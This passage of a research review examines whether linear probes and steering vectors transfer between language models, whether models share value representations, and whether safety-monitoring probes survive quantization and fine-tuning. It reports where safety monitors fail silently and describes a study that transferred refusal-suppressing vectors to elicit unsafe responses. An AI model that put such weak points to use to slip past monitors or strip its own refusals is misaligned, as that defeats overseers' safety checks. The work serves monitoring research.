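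- In the mathematics task, the probe reads the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the final answer will be correct, using 300 anchors.

The trivia and safety tests used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The mathematics tests used four models from four families. Each model in turn served as the target. Bakker and Louizos report the average over all source probes and a calibrated result, which uses the source probe that did best on the other source models. Choosing this probe requires labels from the source models but none from the target.

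The next table gives AUROCs. The trivia rows give results for the probe that predicts the correct option, on questions with two answer options.

| Data | Ordinary probe trained in the target | Anchored probe trained in the target | Transferred, average | Transferred, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
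| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

The second and third columns show that replacing activations with angles loses little of the information that a linear probe can use. For mathematics, the transferred probe did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the target's own labels. This may be partly because the transferred probe used all layers, while the ordinary probe used only one.

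Bakker and Louizos measure how much performance a probe keeps after transfer by dividing its AUROC above chance by that of an anchored probe trained in the target model. In mathematics, calibrated transfer kept (0.780 − 0.5)/(0.818 − 0.5), or 88.1%. It kept 99.1% when predicting the model's choice of option, 90.7% when predicting the correct option, and 85.0% in the safety task.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are a useful control because they have the same width and number of layers, so an ordinary probe from one can run on the other unchanged. Across the trivia tests, ordinary probes averaged 0.480 in the other model. Their individual results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, as we might expect if a direction in one model has an arbitrary meaning in the other. Anchored probes averaged 0.940 on the same tests. In the safety task, ordinary probes averaged 0.497, while anchored probes scored between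 0.824 and 0.895 in three of the four comparisons and 0.429 in the fourth.

Not all of the six models are independent, since Llama-3.2-3B descends from Llama-3.1-8B. But common ancestry can't explain most of the success, because transfer in the safety task averaged 0.808 between families, compared with 0.849 within a family. The trivia probes also worked on three models outside the original six, OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B, with average AUROCs of 0.902 to 0.944 for the correct option.

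Transferring a probe between models may even filter out some fragile correlates. When Bakker and Louizos shortened the trivia prompt, ordinary probes predicting the correct option lost an average of 0.111 in their own model, while calibrated transferred probes changed by only 0.011. They suggest that the best probes within one model rely on features specific to that model and prompt, which a probe that works across models cannot use. They call this interpretation tentative because they tested only a few changes to the prompt.

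### Where the anchored probes failed

On TruthfulQA, the loss was concentrated in one target model, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from all five other models performed near chance on it, with an average AUROC of 0.464, so choosing a different source model could not help. An anchored probe trained in Llama-3.2-3B itself still performed well, so that model's activations did contain the information.

Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate of the six models on these questions, answering 55.8% correctly. Probes carried into more accurate models tended to score higher. Across 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the average AUROC of the probes carried into it was 0.976. Tests within the Llama family showed the same pattern. A probe trained in a 1-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.948 in the 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.960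 of a probe trained there. A probe carried in the opposite direction scored 0.505.

Bakker and Louizos suggest that larger models may rely on richer distinctions that the smallest one lacks or encodes differently. The transferred probes may also have detected mainly which option the model was about to choose. Such a probe could predict the correct answer in a model that usually answers correctly, but it would fail in one that often answers wrongly. Probes for the model's upcoming choice also transferred almost perfectly, with calibrated AUROCs of 0.983 to 0.999. Researchers could test this explanation by scoring the transferred probes only on questions that the target model gets wrong.

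Safety monitoring transferred less reliably to the three outside models:

| Target | BeaverTails, transferred | BeaverTails, trained in the target | Toxic-chat, transferred | Toxic-chat, trained in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.951 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.856 | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.852 | 0.669 | 0.731 |

The BeaverTails results are very uncertain because Llama Guard marked only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' responses as unsafe, or about two to ten in a test set of 200. One OLMo test set contained no unsafe responses, so Bakker and Louizos had to leave it out. On Toxic-chat, where 9% to 12% of responses were unsafe, transferring a probe to OLMo worked nearly as well as training a new one. The weak result for GPT-OSS is partly due to the task, since even the probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached only 0.731.

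The clearest failure was in mathematics. Probes carried to GPT-OSS had AUROCs of 0.531 with 1,000 training examples and 0.524 with 2,000, while anchored probes trained in GPT-OSS reached 0.785 and 0.787. More labels from the source models did not help. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Bakker and Louizos name this as a possible cause but could not separate it from other differences. GPT-OSS also ran at medium reasoning effort, so its first 128 tokens may have been a different kind of text from the other models' worked solutions. The trivia probes transferred to GPT-OSS very well, so whatever caused the failure in mathematics did not affect every task.

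Transfer also looks better when measured by AUROC than it would at the thresholds a monitor might use. On BeaverTails, an anchored probe trained in the target model caught 82.0% of unsafe responses at a false-positive rate of 10%, while the calibrated transferred probe caught 63.5%. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 65.9% and 53.0%.

Changing the data along with the model lowered performance further. Calibrated probes carried from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and to a new model had an AUROC of 0.651. But anchored probes that stayed in their own model reached only 0.702 on the new data, so most of the loss came from the change of data rather than the change of model.

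### Does common geometry predict transfer?

Bakker and Louizos also tested whether models arrange the anchors similarly, which bears directly on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They took the distances between all pairs of 600 anchors in two models, hid the identities of the target model's anchors, and had an algorithm match the anchors using only the distances. It matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. Safety probes had an average AUROC of 0.790 with the recovered matches, 0.832 with the true matches, and 0.548 with random ones.

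This is strong evidence that the two arrangements have something in common. But the similarity was much weaker between model families. For Toxic-chat, the algorithm identified 46.8% of anchors between models of the same family and 5.3% between models of different families.

Similarity was also a poor predictor of whether a probe would work. Across 90 combinations of models and data, the rank correlation between agreement in the anchors' distances and the transferred probes' AUROC was 0.146, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to 0.256. Two models can arrange examples similarly overall and still differ in the small part of the arrangement that a probe uses. Evidence for the general hypothesis therefore doesn't remove the need to test each probe.

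### Aligning only what the probes read

Lee and Kondor applied their idea of the probe-visible quotient to a set of safety monitors. They trained 11 linear probes in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, for toxicity, jailbreaking, sentiment and other properties, and stacked their weights into an 11-row matrix. A standard decomposition of this matrix gives at most 11 coordinates that determine all the probes' scores. They then used unlabelled text to map each target model's activations to these coordinates by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large weights. This let them apply the original probes in the target model.

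The main test across model families was the transfer to Mistral-7B. As controls, the table includes the AUROC in the source model and in a model with random weights.

| Property | Qwen-7B (source) | Qwen-3B | Mistral-7B | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
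| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The sentiment and toxicity probes transferred well to Mistral, while the jailbreaking probe lost most of its signal. A developer could not have predicted this from the Qwen-7B scores alone, because the jailbreaking and sentiment probes were almost equally accurate there. The random-weight control matters most for harmful content, where it scored 0.632, so part of Mistral's 0.773 may come from text features that almost any network preserves.

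Lee and Kondor also used the transferred probes to choose the best of eight sampled responses to each prompt. With this selection, Mistral gave substantive answers to 58.4% of harmful requests, down from 73.8%, and refused 5.0% of harmless ones. The scores were therefore of some practical use, but because the selection took place outside the model, it does not show that Mistral uses the same information when it writes.

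A map restricted to what the probes read should carry only the properties that the probes cover. To test this, Lee and Kondor built a set of eight probes and held out three other properties. For each held-out property, they measured how much of its probe's direction in the source lay within the span of the eight directions. They then transferred its probe with the restricted map and with an ordinary map of the full activations. These are the AUROCs in Mistral:

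| Held-out property | Share of its direction covered by the eight probes | Restricted map | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 0.014 | 0.677 | 0.929 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.020 | 0.777 | 0.903 |
| Any harmful content | 0.124 | 0.719 | 0.768 |

Lee and Kondor regard the lower scores as an advantage, because a developer can calculate coverage without labels from the target and reject a monitor that the set does not cover. In a larger test with 21 properties, about 24% had coverage below 0.05 but reached an AUROC of at least 0.75 with the full map in all three targets. They count these as silent failures of the full map, because it does not indicate that the property lies outside the set.

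"Failure" is a strong word here, because the full map carried these probes successfully and a developer with labels from the target would find that they work. Before seeing such labels, however, the developer has no reason to trust them. Coverage doesn't guarantee success either, since jailbreaking was one of the 11 properties in the original set and still transferred poorly to Mistral. For properties within the set of eight, the restricted and full maps gave identical results, so the restriction changes what a developer can check but does not make the covered probes more accurate.

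### Carrying an intervention across

A transferred probe tests whether two models hold corresponding information. Researchers can test whether that information plays a similar role in both models by transferring a steering vector instead. Oozeer and colleagues did this in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), using a map between one layer in each model. According to Sudakov and colleagues, Oozeer's team judged such a map by its effect on behaviour, for example by replacing an activation with its mapped reconstruction and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed.

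Sudakov and colleagues transferred vectors that suppress refusal. They mapped an activation from the target model into the vector's source model, applied the vector there and mapped the resulting change back. On three collections of harmful requests, this produced more unsafe responses than any other alignment method they compared. *PRISM* (2026) describes a related procedure for models that call external tools. It fits a linear map on benign inputs alone, then uses the map to transfer directions from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family.

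Several directions can control refusal in one model, so a transferred vector may work in the target model without matching the direction the target normally uses.

### What a successful transfer leaves open

When a frozen probe works in an independently trained model, the two models share some organisation relevant to the task, but we can't tell from the transfer which features they share.

In the mathematics task, hard problems lead to more wrong answers in most models. A probe that detects a problem's difficulty could predict errors in a new model without detecting anything about that model's own reasoning. The trivia probe that Sudakov and colleagues transferred could do the same. Transfer rules out correlates that exist in only one model, but it does not rule out the difficulty of a question or an instruction to lie, which are available to every model that reads the prompt. An honesty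 probe that detects the instruction might transfer better than one that detects dishonesty, if models represent instructions more uniformly than they represent their own intentions.

The labels in the safety results come from Llama Guard, which classifies a prompt and a response, so each label describes text. A model can represent that a text describes how to make a weapon without treating this as a reason against writing it, and the probe reads activations while the model is writing such texts. A transferred probe that predicts the label therefore shows that both models represent something about the content of their responses, but not that either holds safety as a value.

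The models' own stated judgments also differed from these labels. In a separate test, Bakker and Louizos asked each of the six models whether its response was safe or unsafe. The answers matched Llama Guard's label in 73.3% of cases for BeaverTails and 72.3% for Toxic-chat. Always answering "safe" would have matched about 82% and 80% of the time, respectively. These were fairly small models judging responses cut off at 200 tokens, so their answers may reflect confusion more than different standards. Still, predicting Llama Guard's labels is clearly different from predicting what these models say about safety, and even further from identifying what they value.

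### What a failed transfer leaves open

The target models still contained the property when the transfers above failed. Probes trained in those models could read correctness in GPT-OSS and the right answers in Llama-3.2-3B. In Lee and Kondor's test, the probe for privacy violations scored 0.677 with one map and 0.929 with another in the same Mistral model, so the lower score came from the choice of map.

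The direction of transfer also matters. On BeaverTails, the anchored probe from Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.829 in Mistral, but the Mistral probe had an AUROC of 0.429 in Llama. If the two models simply shared a representation of unsafe content, or simply lacked one, transfer should have succeeded or failed in both directions. The Mistral probe probably relied on features that separate safe from unsafe responses in Mistral but not in Llama. Mistral also gave unsafe responses more often than the other models, so the probe's training examples may have included different kinds of unsafe content. Bakker and Louizos point out that the higher rate alone cannot explain the low AUROC.

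If a probe fails when carried to the target model, the natural next test is to train a new probe there. If the new probe succeeds, the target encodes the property or one of its correlates in a readable form, and the problem was the source probe or the way researchers related the two models. If the new probe also fails, the target may not represent the property, or may represent it at another layer or token position, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

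## What would show a shared value representation, and has anyone found one?

A probe that also works on a separately trained model may be detecting honesty, but it may instead be detecting an instruction to lie, or which texts people generally approve of. Researchers can rule out these alternatives with a series of tests, but none of the four studies closest to the question has run all of them. The best evidence so far is that the relations among 66 values are similar in four models from two families, which is not enough to show that the models share values.

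### Six tests and what they exclude

Suppose the claim is that two separately trained models, A and B, share a representation of honesty.

1. Prediction with the correlates broken. Researchers apply A's honesty probe to data in which honesty no longer goes with pressure to lie, compliance or particular wording. If the probe still works, those correlates can't explain its accuracy.
2. A map fitted without value labels. Researchers fit a map between the models on ordinary text and use it to carry the probe to B. If the probe works there, they have not simply trained a new probe in B under another name.
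3. Held-out values and contexts. The same map also carries probes for values and situations that played no part in choosing the text, the layers or the settings. This makes it unlikely that the honesty result was a lucky match after many attempts.
4. The same effect from an intervention. A vector that makes A more honest also makes B more honest after passing through the map. This excludes the possibility that B holds the information but does not use it, or uses it only to follow which characters in a story are lying.
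5. Specificity. The vector changes honesty much more than it changes sentiment, agreement with the user or the topic of the reply, and more than a random direction of the same length does. This excludes broader features that happen to affect honesty.
6. Preserved relations among several values. Honesty stands in the same relation to other values in B as it does in A. This makes it unlikely that one broad axis accounts for all the matches.

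A claim about shared values needs all six tests, because an alternative explanation that fails one can pass several others. A detector of instructions to lie could transfer to B and work in new contexts, and only the test that breaks the correlates would reveal it. An axis of general approval is harder to exclude. People usually approve of honest answers, so such an axis could predict honesty on varied data, transfer to B and make both models more honest when researchers add it. It would fail the specificity test, because adding it would also make both models more positive about films, politicians and the user's poetry.

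The tests also need reference points. A transferred vector with half the effect of one computed in B may be a success if a random direction has no effect, or a failure if a random direction has nearly as much effect as the transferred vector.

### Honesty, harm avoidance and loyalty

To test whether relations between values are preserved across models, researchers could find directions for honesty, harm avoidance and loyalty in each of three models, then calculate the cosines between the directions within each model. Rotating a model's coordinates doesn't change these cosines, so researchers can compare them across models without a map from one model's coordinates to another's.

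| Pair of values | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and harm avoidance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Harm avoidance and loyalty | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| Honesty and loyalty | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.49 |

In model C, each direction has a component of 0.7 along an axis of general approval, and the remaining parts are orthogonal to one another. The cosine between any two directions is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A researcher who compared only honesty in A and C might find a good match, because A's honesty direction may also contain some approval. The cosines show that every pair of values is equally similar in C, unlike in A.

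A single axis could not produce the pattern in A and B. If honesty and loyalty both lay towards the same end of the axis as harm avoidance, their cosine with each other would be positive. Unrelated directions would also be unlikely to produce the pattern by chance, since their cosines would be close to zero.

Three values give only three cosines to rank. These have six possible orders, so two models with unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. Ten values give 45 pairs to compare, and 66 values give 2,145. Even with more values, an invertible map that is not a rotation can change angles without changing a model's outputs, so two models could hold corresponding representations and still have different cosines. This makes a mismatch weaker evidence than a match.

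Even a match over many values may reflect only what the words mean. Novels, news reports and advice columns often describe people choosing between telling the truth and protecting a friend. A model trained on such texts will learn that honesty and loyalty can conflict, whether or not it tends to act on either. A judge and a con artist could draw the same diagram of which values support each other, because both understand the values, but the diagrams would not show how either of them behaves.

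The cosines between the three directions also can't show whether a model tends to act on the values or against them. If we reverse all three directions in model A, so that they point towards dishonesty, harm and disloyalty, every cosine stays the same.

### One axis for "good" and "true"

There is good evidence that models have something like the axis of general approval. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, studied eight chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and five sizes of Qwen2.5. They asked each model whether it supported or opposed statements on contested topics, such as the legality of abortion. They took the direction along which the activations at the last token varied most. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation at layer 28, and an activation's position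 along it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decision.

Lu and colleagues then added the direction to the model's activations during other tasks. This changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative, although they had used no headlines to find the direction. It also changed the model's choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on its choice between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". The direction therefore does more than favour one answer position or disturb the model's output in general. They found such a direction in all eight models, and adding it affected both value judgments and headline judgments in each.

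The axis also tracked judgments of fact. When the 14-billion-parameter model judged statements such as "a comes before b", their positions along the axis correlated at 0.995 with their positions along a separately derived truth axis. For the valence of single words, the correlation was 0.964. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model represents what is good and what is true on a shared dimension.

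The correlations are less decisive than they look, because they compare positions along two directions, not the directions themselves. Suppose true and false statements form two equally large clusters, equally spread in every direction, with centres ten standard deviations apart. Now take two directions in the same plane, 30 degrees either side of the line between the centres. The cosine between them is only 0.5, but the statements' positions along them correlate at 0.97 because both directions separate the clusters. The effects of adding the axis do not depend on these correlations, so they are better evidence that judgments of value, sentiment and truth have something in common.

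Any claim about honesty therefore needs the specificity test. Researchers usually find a value's direction by contrasting replies that follow the value with replies that violate it, and a model may well represent the first kind as better than the second. The resulting direction would then include some of the general axis. If every model has such an axis, researchers could match directions for "honesty", "harm avoidance" and "loyalty" across all of them without finding anything specific to those values.

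Lu and colleagues found the axis separately in each of eight models and did not map one model's axis into another, so their results show only that the same procedure gives similar results in each model. The same limit applies to the 13 refusal directions that Arditi and colleagues found. The axis also seems to track what the model accepts more than what is true. In smaller models such as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, it matched the model's own answers well but the correct answers less well.

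### The Schwartz circle

To test relations among values, researchers need a set of values and an expectation of how they relate. Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory provides both. It distinguishes ten basic values that people hold across cultures, including benevolence, security, power and hedonism, and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as benevolence and achievement, tend to conflict. The ten values also form four larger groups: openness to change, conservation, self-transcendence and self-enhancement.

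Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for this circle in language models. They collected 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots and had each model answer them once without instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. For each value, the researchers computed one vector per condition by taking the difference between the average activations of the two sets of replies. They then calculated the direction that the two vectors had most in common, and checked whether the directions for the ten values formed the circle.

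In Qwen2.5-7B, a two-dimensional plot of the ten directions captures 72.5% of the variation among them, and related values lie close together. Han and colleagues measured how well this arrangement fits Schwartz's circle by rotating and scaling it to match as closely as possible, where 1 is a perfect fit. This produces a partial fit even for random directions, so the difference between the model's fit and the random fit matters more than the model's fit alone.

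| Model | Four groups: value directions | Four groups: random directions | Ten values: value directions | Ten values: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.294 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.244 | 0.239 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.254 | 0.247 |

For the four groups, the value directions fit better than random ones in all three models, although the 95% intervals overlap. For the ten separate values, the difference is clear only in Qwen2.5-7B and is less than 0.01 in the other two models. A second comparison is more favourable to the theory. When Han and colleagues kept the real directions but shuffled the names of the values, the fit for the ten values fell to about 0.17 in every model, so the order of the values is not arbitrary.

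Han and colleagues also report that the circle is preserved in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5-32B and two Qwen3 models, and they call the representation "architecture-agnostic". For these four models, they show plots in which neighbouring values appear close together but give no measured fit. Plots alone are weak evidence, because random directions came so close to the real ones in two of the three models with measurements.

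This result also does not establish a shared representation, because Han and colleagues compared each model with Schwartz's theory and not with the other models. A fit of 0.24 to 0.29 leaves more than 70% of the arrangement unexplained, and two models can each fit the theory that well while differing in the rest. The models may share the circle because people wrote about values in this way, which would be consistent with the word-meaning explanation.

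The study provides stronger evidence that the vectors affect behaviour. Han and colleagues added vectors derived from English text while the models answered Schwartz's questionnaire for measuring people's values. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores for the targeted value rose by an average of 1.74 points on a six-point scale with the uninstructed vectors and 2.21 with the instructed ones. The averages cover English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so the effect does not depend on English wording. Gemma's scores rose by 0.90 and 1.81. On a separate benchmark, a vector for power made Qwen2.5-7B seek power more often, and a vector for benevolence made it do so less often.

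But part of each instructed vector is unrelated to any particular value. When Han and colleagues subtracted each uninstructed vector from its instructed counterpart, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. Adding their average made Llama and Qwen models somewhat more likely to follow an instruction about grammatical gender in a translation. Value vectors derived from instructed replies may therefore capture a general tendency to follow prompts, which could easily match across models.

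### Relations among 66 values

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) directly compared how values relate to one another in different models. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Some are moral in the ordinary sense, such as giving honest feedback when a user hopes for praise. Others concern good service, such as avoiding padding or fixing only the code the user asked about. The models were two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Qwen3, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

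For every value, each model wrote replies under prompts that favoured the value and under prompts that opposed it. Liu and colleagues used the difference between the two average activations as the value's vector, then calculated the cosine between every pair of vectors in the same model, which gave 2,145 cosines per model. If two models rank the pairs in the same order, from the most similar values to the most opposed, the rank correlation between their cosines is 1.

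The correlations averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. Each model was included twice, once for each of the two training methods the study examined. The 16 comparisons between an Olmo and a Qwen model averaged 0.83, and the 12 within a family averaged 0.86. Being in the same family therefore made little difference, as we would expect if separately trained models had learned much the same relations among these values.

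The result also held for a set of values not used to develop the method. Liu and colleagues compared 266 values, which other researchers had drawn from Claude's conversations with users, in a larger Olmo model and Qwen3-8B, and found a correlation of 0.82. The match was much weaker when they sorted the values in each model into four groups, scoring 0.24 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping. A group of values related to rigorous work appeared in both models, but some of the Qwen model's other groups were split in the Olmo model. The models therefore match on which pairs of values are broadly similar, but much less on the boundaries between kinds of value.

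One broad axis could explain the correlation of 0.84 only if it contributed unequally to the 66 vectors. A general approval axis that contributed equally to all of them would raise every cosine by a similar amount and leave their order unchanged. Many of the 66 values are about being direct, such as not moralising, not refusing because of unlikely misuse and not adding needless caveats. Others are about being cautious, such as admitting uncertainty or holding back in unfamiliar situations. A single axis from cautious to direct would make the cosines high within each set and low between them, and it could produce much of the agreement between models. Removing the most prominent axis from each model's vectors and recalculating the correlation would test this.

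General obedience to prompts is a less likely explanation here than in Han and colleagues' work. Both sets of replies follow their prompts, one for the value and one against it, so subtracting one set's average from the other's should remove most of the effect of obedience.

### Do the relations predict behaviour?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the relations among the vectors are connected to what models do. They trained separate versions of each model to follow single values and observed how the training changed behaviour on the other values. They placed the models in 11,188 situations in which following one value requires a different action from following the other. A model that followed a value in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards would score 0.5, because the training had closed half of the gap to 100%.

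Values with similar vectors tended to benefit from each other's training. The best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89. A text encoder that compared only written descriptions of the values reached 0.05. This counts against the simplest word-meaning explanation, in which the vectors only reflect how similar the definitions sound. The encoder did much better when it compared the models' replies instead, though still not as well as the activations. How a model applies a value in its replies therefore predicts these effects better than the value's definition does.

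The correlation of 0.84 between models has no comparable baseline. All the models received the same prompts for each value, and they may have written similar replies. An encoder given only those replies might also produce relations among values that hardly change from one model to the next. If so, the agreement would show that the models write similar things when told to be honest or loyal, which they could do without representing the values alike.

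The effects of training also agreed between models, with an average correlation of 0.76. The breakdown shows where this agreement comes from:

| What is the same in the comparison | Correlation between the effects of training |
|---|---|
| Training method and data, with different models | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| The model, with different training methods and data | 0.60 to 0.69 |

Two different models given the same training resembled each other more than one model resembled itself after two kinds of training. The training data may therefore explain more of the common pattern than anything inside the models. For example, if most training examples of honesty were also blunt, training on them would make every model blunter. But the models did respond to the same data in much the same way, and the cosines, taken from activations that Liu and colleagues recorded before the training, predicted part of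 that response.

### When researchers supply the common space

A different kind of study compares models' answers to questionnaires. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and converted the answers into a score for each of Schwartz's ten values. They also scored about 95,000 people on these values, using their answers to the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022, which placed every model and person in the same ten-dimensional space.

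Most models gave answers unlike those of any national population in the survey. The typical distance between people was 0.527. In the main comparison, the commercial models were on average 0.984 from the human mean, and the openly available ones 0.752. Nine of the 12 commercial models were closest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, which made up 10.5% of the human sample. Only one of the ten open models was closest to that type. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have an internal value system, which in the most advanced ones has settled into a narrow core.

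In this study the researchers defined the common space before any model answered a question. Any respondent to the questionnaire gets ten scores, even a program that answers at random. Two models that are close together in the space gave similar answers, but they may have computed them from quite different activations. Han and colleagues also used Schwartz's ten values, but the angles between their vectors came from the models' activations and could have failed to match the theory. Liu and colleagues went further and compared those angles between models without requiring them to fit any theory.

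Questionnaires do provide evidence about priorities, which the angles do not. GPT-4o scored stimulation, universalism and achievement highest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored universalism, hedonism and benevolence highest. Both models could represent the same circle of ten values and still answer differently. These priorities also depend on the situation. When Zhang and colleagues described social norms in the prompt, the answers shifted significantly on eight of the ten values, and when they described a hierarchy, on six.

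### How the studies compare

| Test | Lu and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with the correlates broken | Partly: the axis held across two answer formats | No | No | No: answers only |
| Map fitted without value labels | No map | No map | No map; compares cosines directly | No: the researchers chose the space |
| Held-out values and contexts | Partly: new tasks, same model | Partly: new languages and tests, same model | Partly: 266 further values in two models | No: answers only |
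| Same intervention effect after mapping | No: a separate axis for each model | No: separate vectors for each model | No | No |
| Specificity | The axis also shifts sentiment | Weak: close to random directions in two of three models | Partly: beats written descriptions, but general axes remain possible | No |
| Preserved relations among values | No: one axis | Weak: each model compared with a theory | Yes, for overall similarity; weak for groups | No: relations between answers only |

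Liu and colleagues come closest, because they have strong evidence for the last test and partial evidence for two others. None of the four studies passes the second or the fourth test, both of which need a map between the models' activations. Other researchers have carried vectors from one model to another, as Sudakov and colleagues did for refusal, but nobody in these four studies did so for a value. A success in one study also can't make up for a weakness in another, since the studies examined different values, found the directions in different ways and mostly used different models.

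### Understanding a value and being governed by it

The case for reading these results as shared values rests on several findings taken together. In models built separately by different companies and institutes, 66 values have much the same relations to one another. These relations extend to hundreds of other values and help predict how training on one value will change behaviour on another. They are also correlated with how firmly a model keeps to its values. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated the set into the conversation. Models trained on sets with more similar vectors were more likely to return to their values, with a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.12 for similarity between written descriptions. Han and colleagues added value vectors to models' activations, and the answers moved towards the corresponding value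 in most of the models and languages they tested. It would be surprising if representations with all these properties only recorded how people use words.

However, all these findings are compatible with models that share an understanding of values but use it differently. Liu and colleagues adopt the psychologist Milton Rokeach's definition of values as standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge. Their own experiment illustrates that the relations among vectors fall far short of this definition. They measured the relations in a model once, then trained dozens of versions of it, each to put a different value first. The training moved the versions toward their intended values, closing on average between 26% and 42% of the gap. The relations measured beforehand can't have determined which value the model would follow, because the same relations preceded dozens of different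 priorities.

The steering results have a similar weakness. Han and colleagues could steer the same model towards power or towards benevolence, although the two conflict, so a vector's success does not show that its value governs the model. A more natural explanation is that the model can act on many values when something inside it or in the prompt triggers them. Steering shows which behaviours the model can produce, but we would need to observe it without steering to learn which ones it tends to produce.

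The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that separately trained models probably learn similar relations among values, or at least among the ways of replying that express them. Such a shared understanding may be useful for monitoring even if the models' priorities differ. There is currently no direct evidence that honesty is a shared value in the sense that it guides both models.

Researchers could look for a shared value representation by combining existing methods. They could fit a map between an Olmo and a Qwen model on ordinary text, remove the general approval axis and use the map to transfer the honesty vector from one model to the other. They would then place both models in situations where honesty conflicts with loyalty, without naming either value, and record each model's choices with no intervention, with the vector added and with the honesty direction removed. If removing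 the direction made both models less honest in the same situations, without changing their sentiment or their agreement with users, the word-meaning explanation would be much harder to defend. If adding the vector changed both models' choices but removing the direction changed only one model's, both models would represent honesty, but only one would rely on that representation in producing its answers.

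## Does a probe keep working when its model is updated?

A company that monitors a model with a probe will eventually change the model. It may quantize the weights (store them with fewer bits to save memory), fine-tune the model on new data, or move to the developer's next release. The updated model usually has the same width and number of layers as the old one and often starts from its weights, so the company can run the frozen probe on it without fitting a map between the two models' activations. But the update may have changed the activations enough to make the probe's scores wrong.

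Three studies from 2026 tested frozen probes on updated models, and their results seem to conflict. In one, fine-tuning often made probes much less accurate. In another, accuracy hardly changed, even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by up to 35 degrees. In the third, accuracy was also stable, but one update increased the false alarm rate fifteenfold.

### Quantization and fine-tuning

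*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes for four properties in two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The harmfulness probe detects harmful requests, and the privacy probe detects personal information in a text. The high-stakes probe distinguishes high-stakes prompts from others, using prompts that Duan generated from matched templates. The refusal probe separates safe prompts from unsafe ones that resemble them, so its labels do not record whether the model refused.

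Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. Duan then froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of the two models. Five of the updates were kinds of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Duan trained three adapters, for following instructions, for safe behaviour and for removing personal information. Running each adapter both separately and merged into the model's weights gave six updates. The seventh LoRA update, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a model that was already quantized.

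With several layers and five training samples per probe, this gave 2,520 cases. Duan counts a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as no longer usable.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits when the model is loaded | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Quantization of the weights only, in advance | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
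| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

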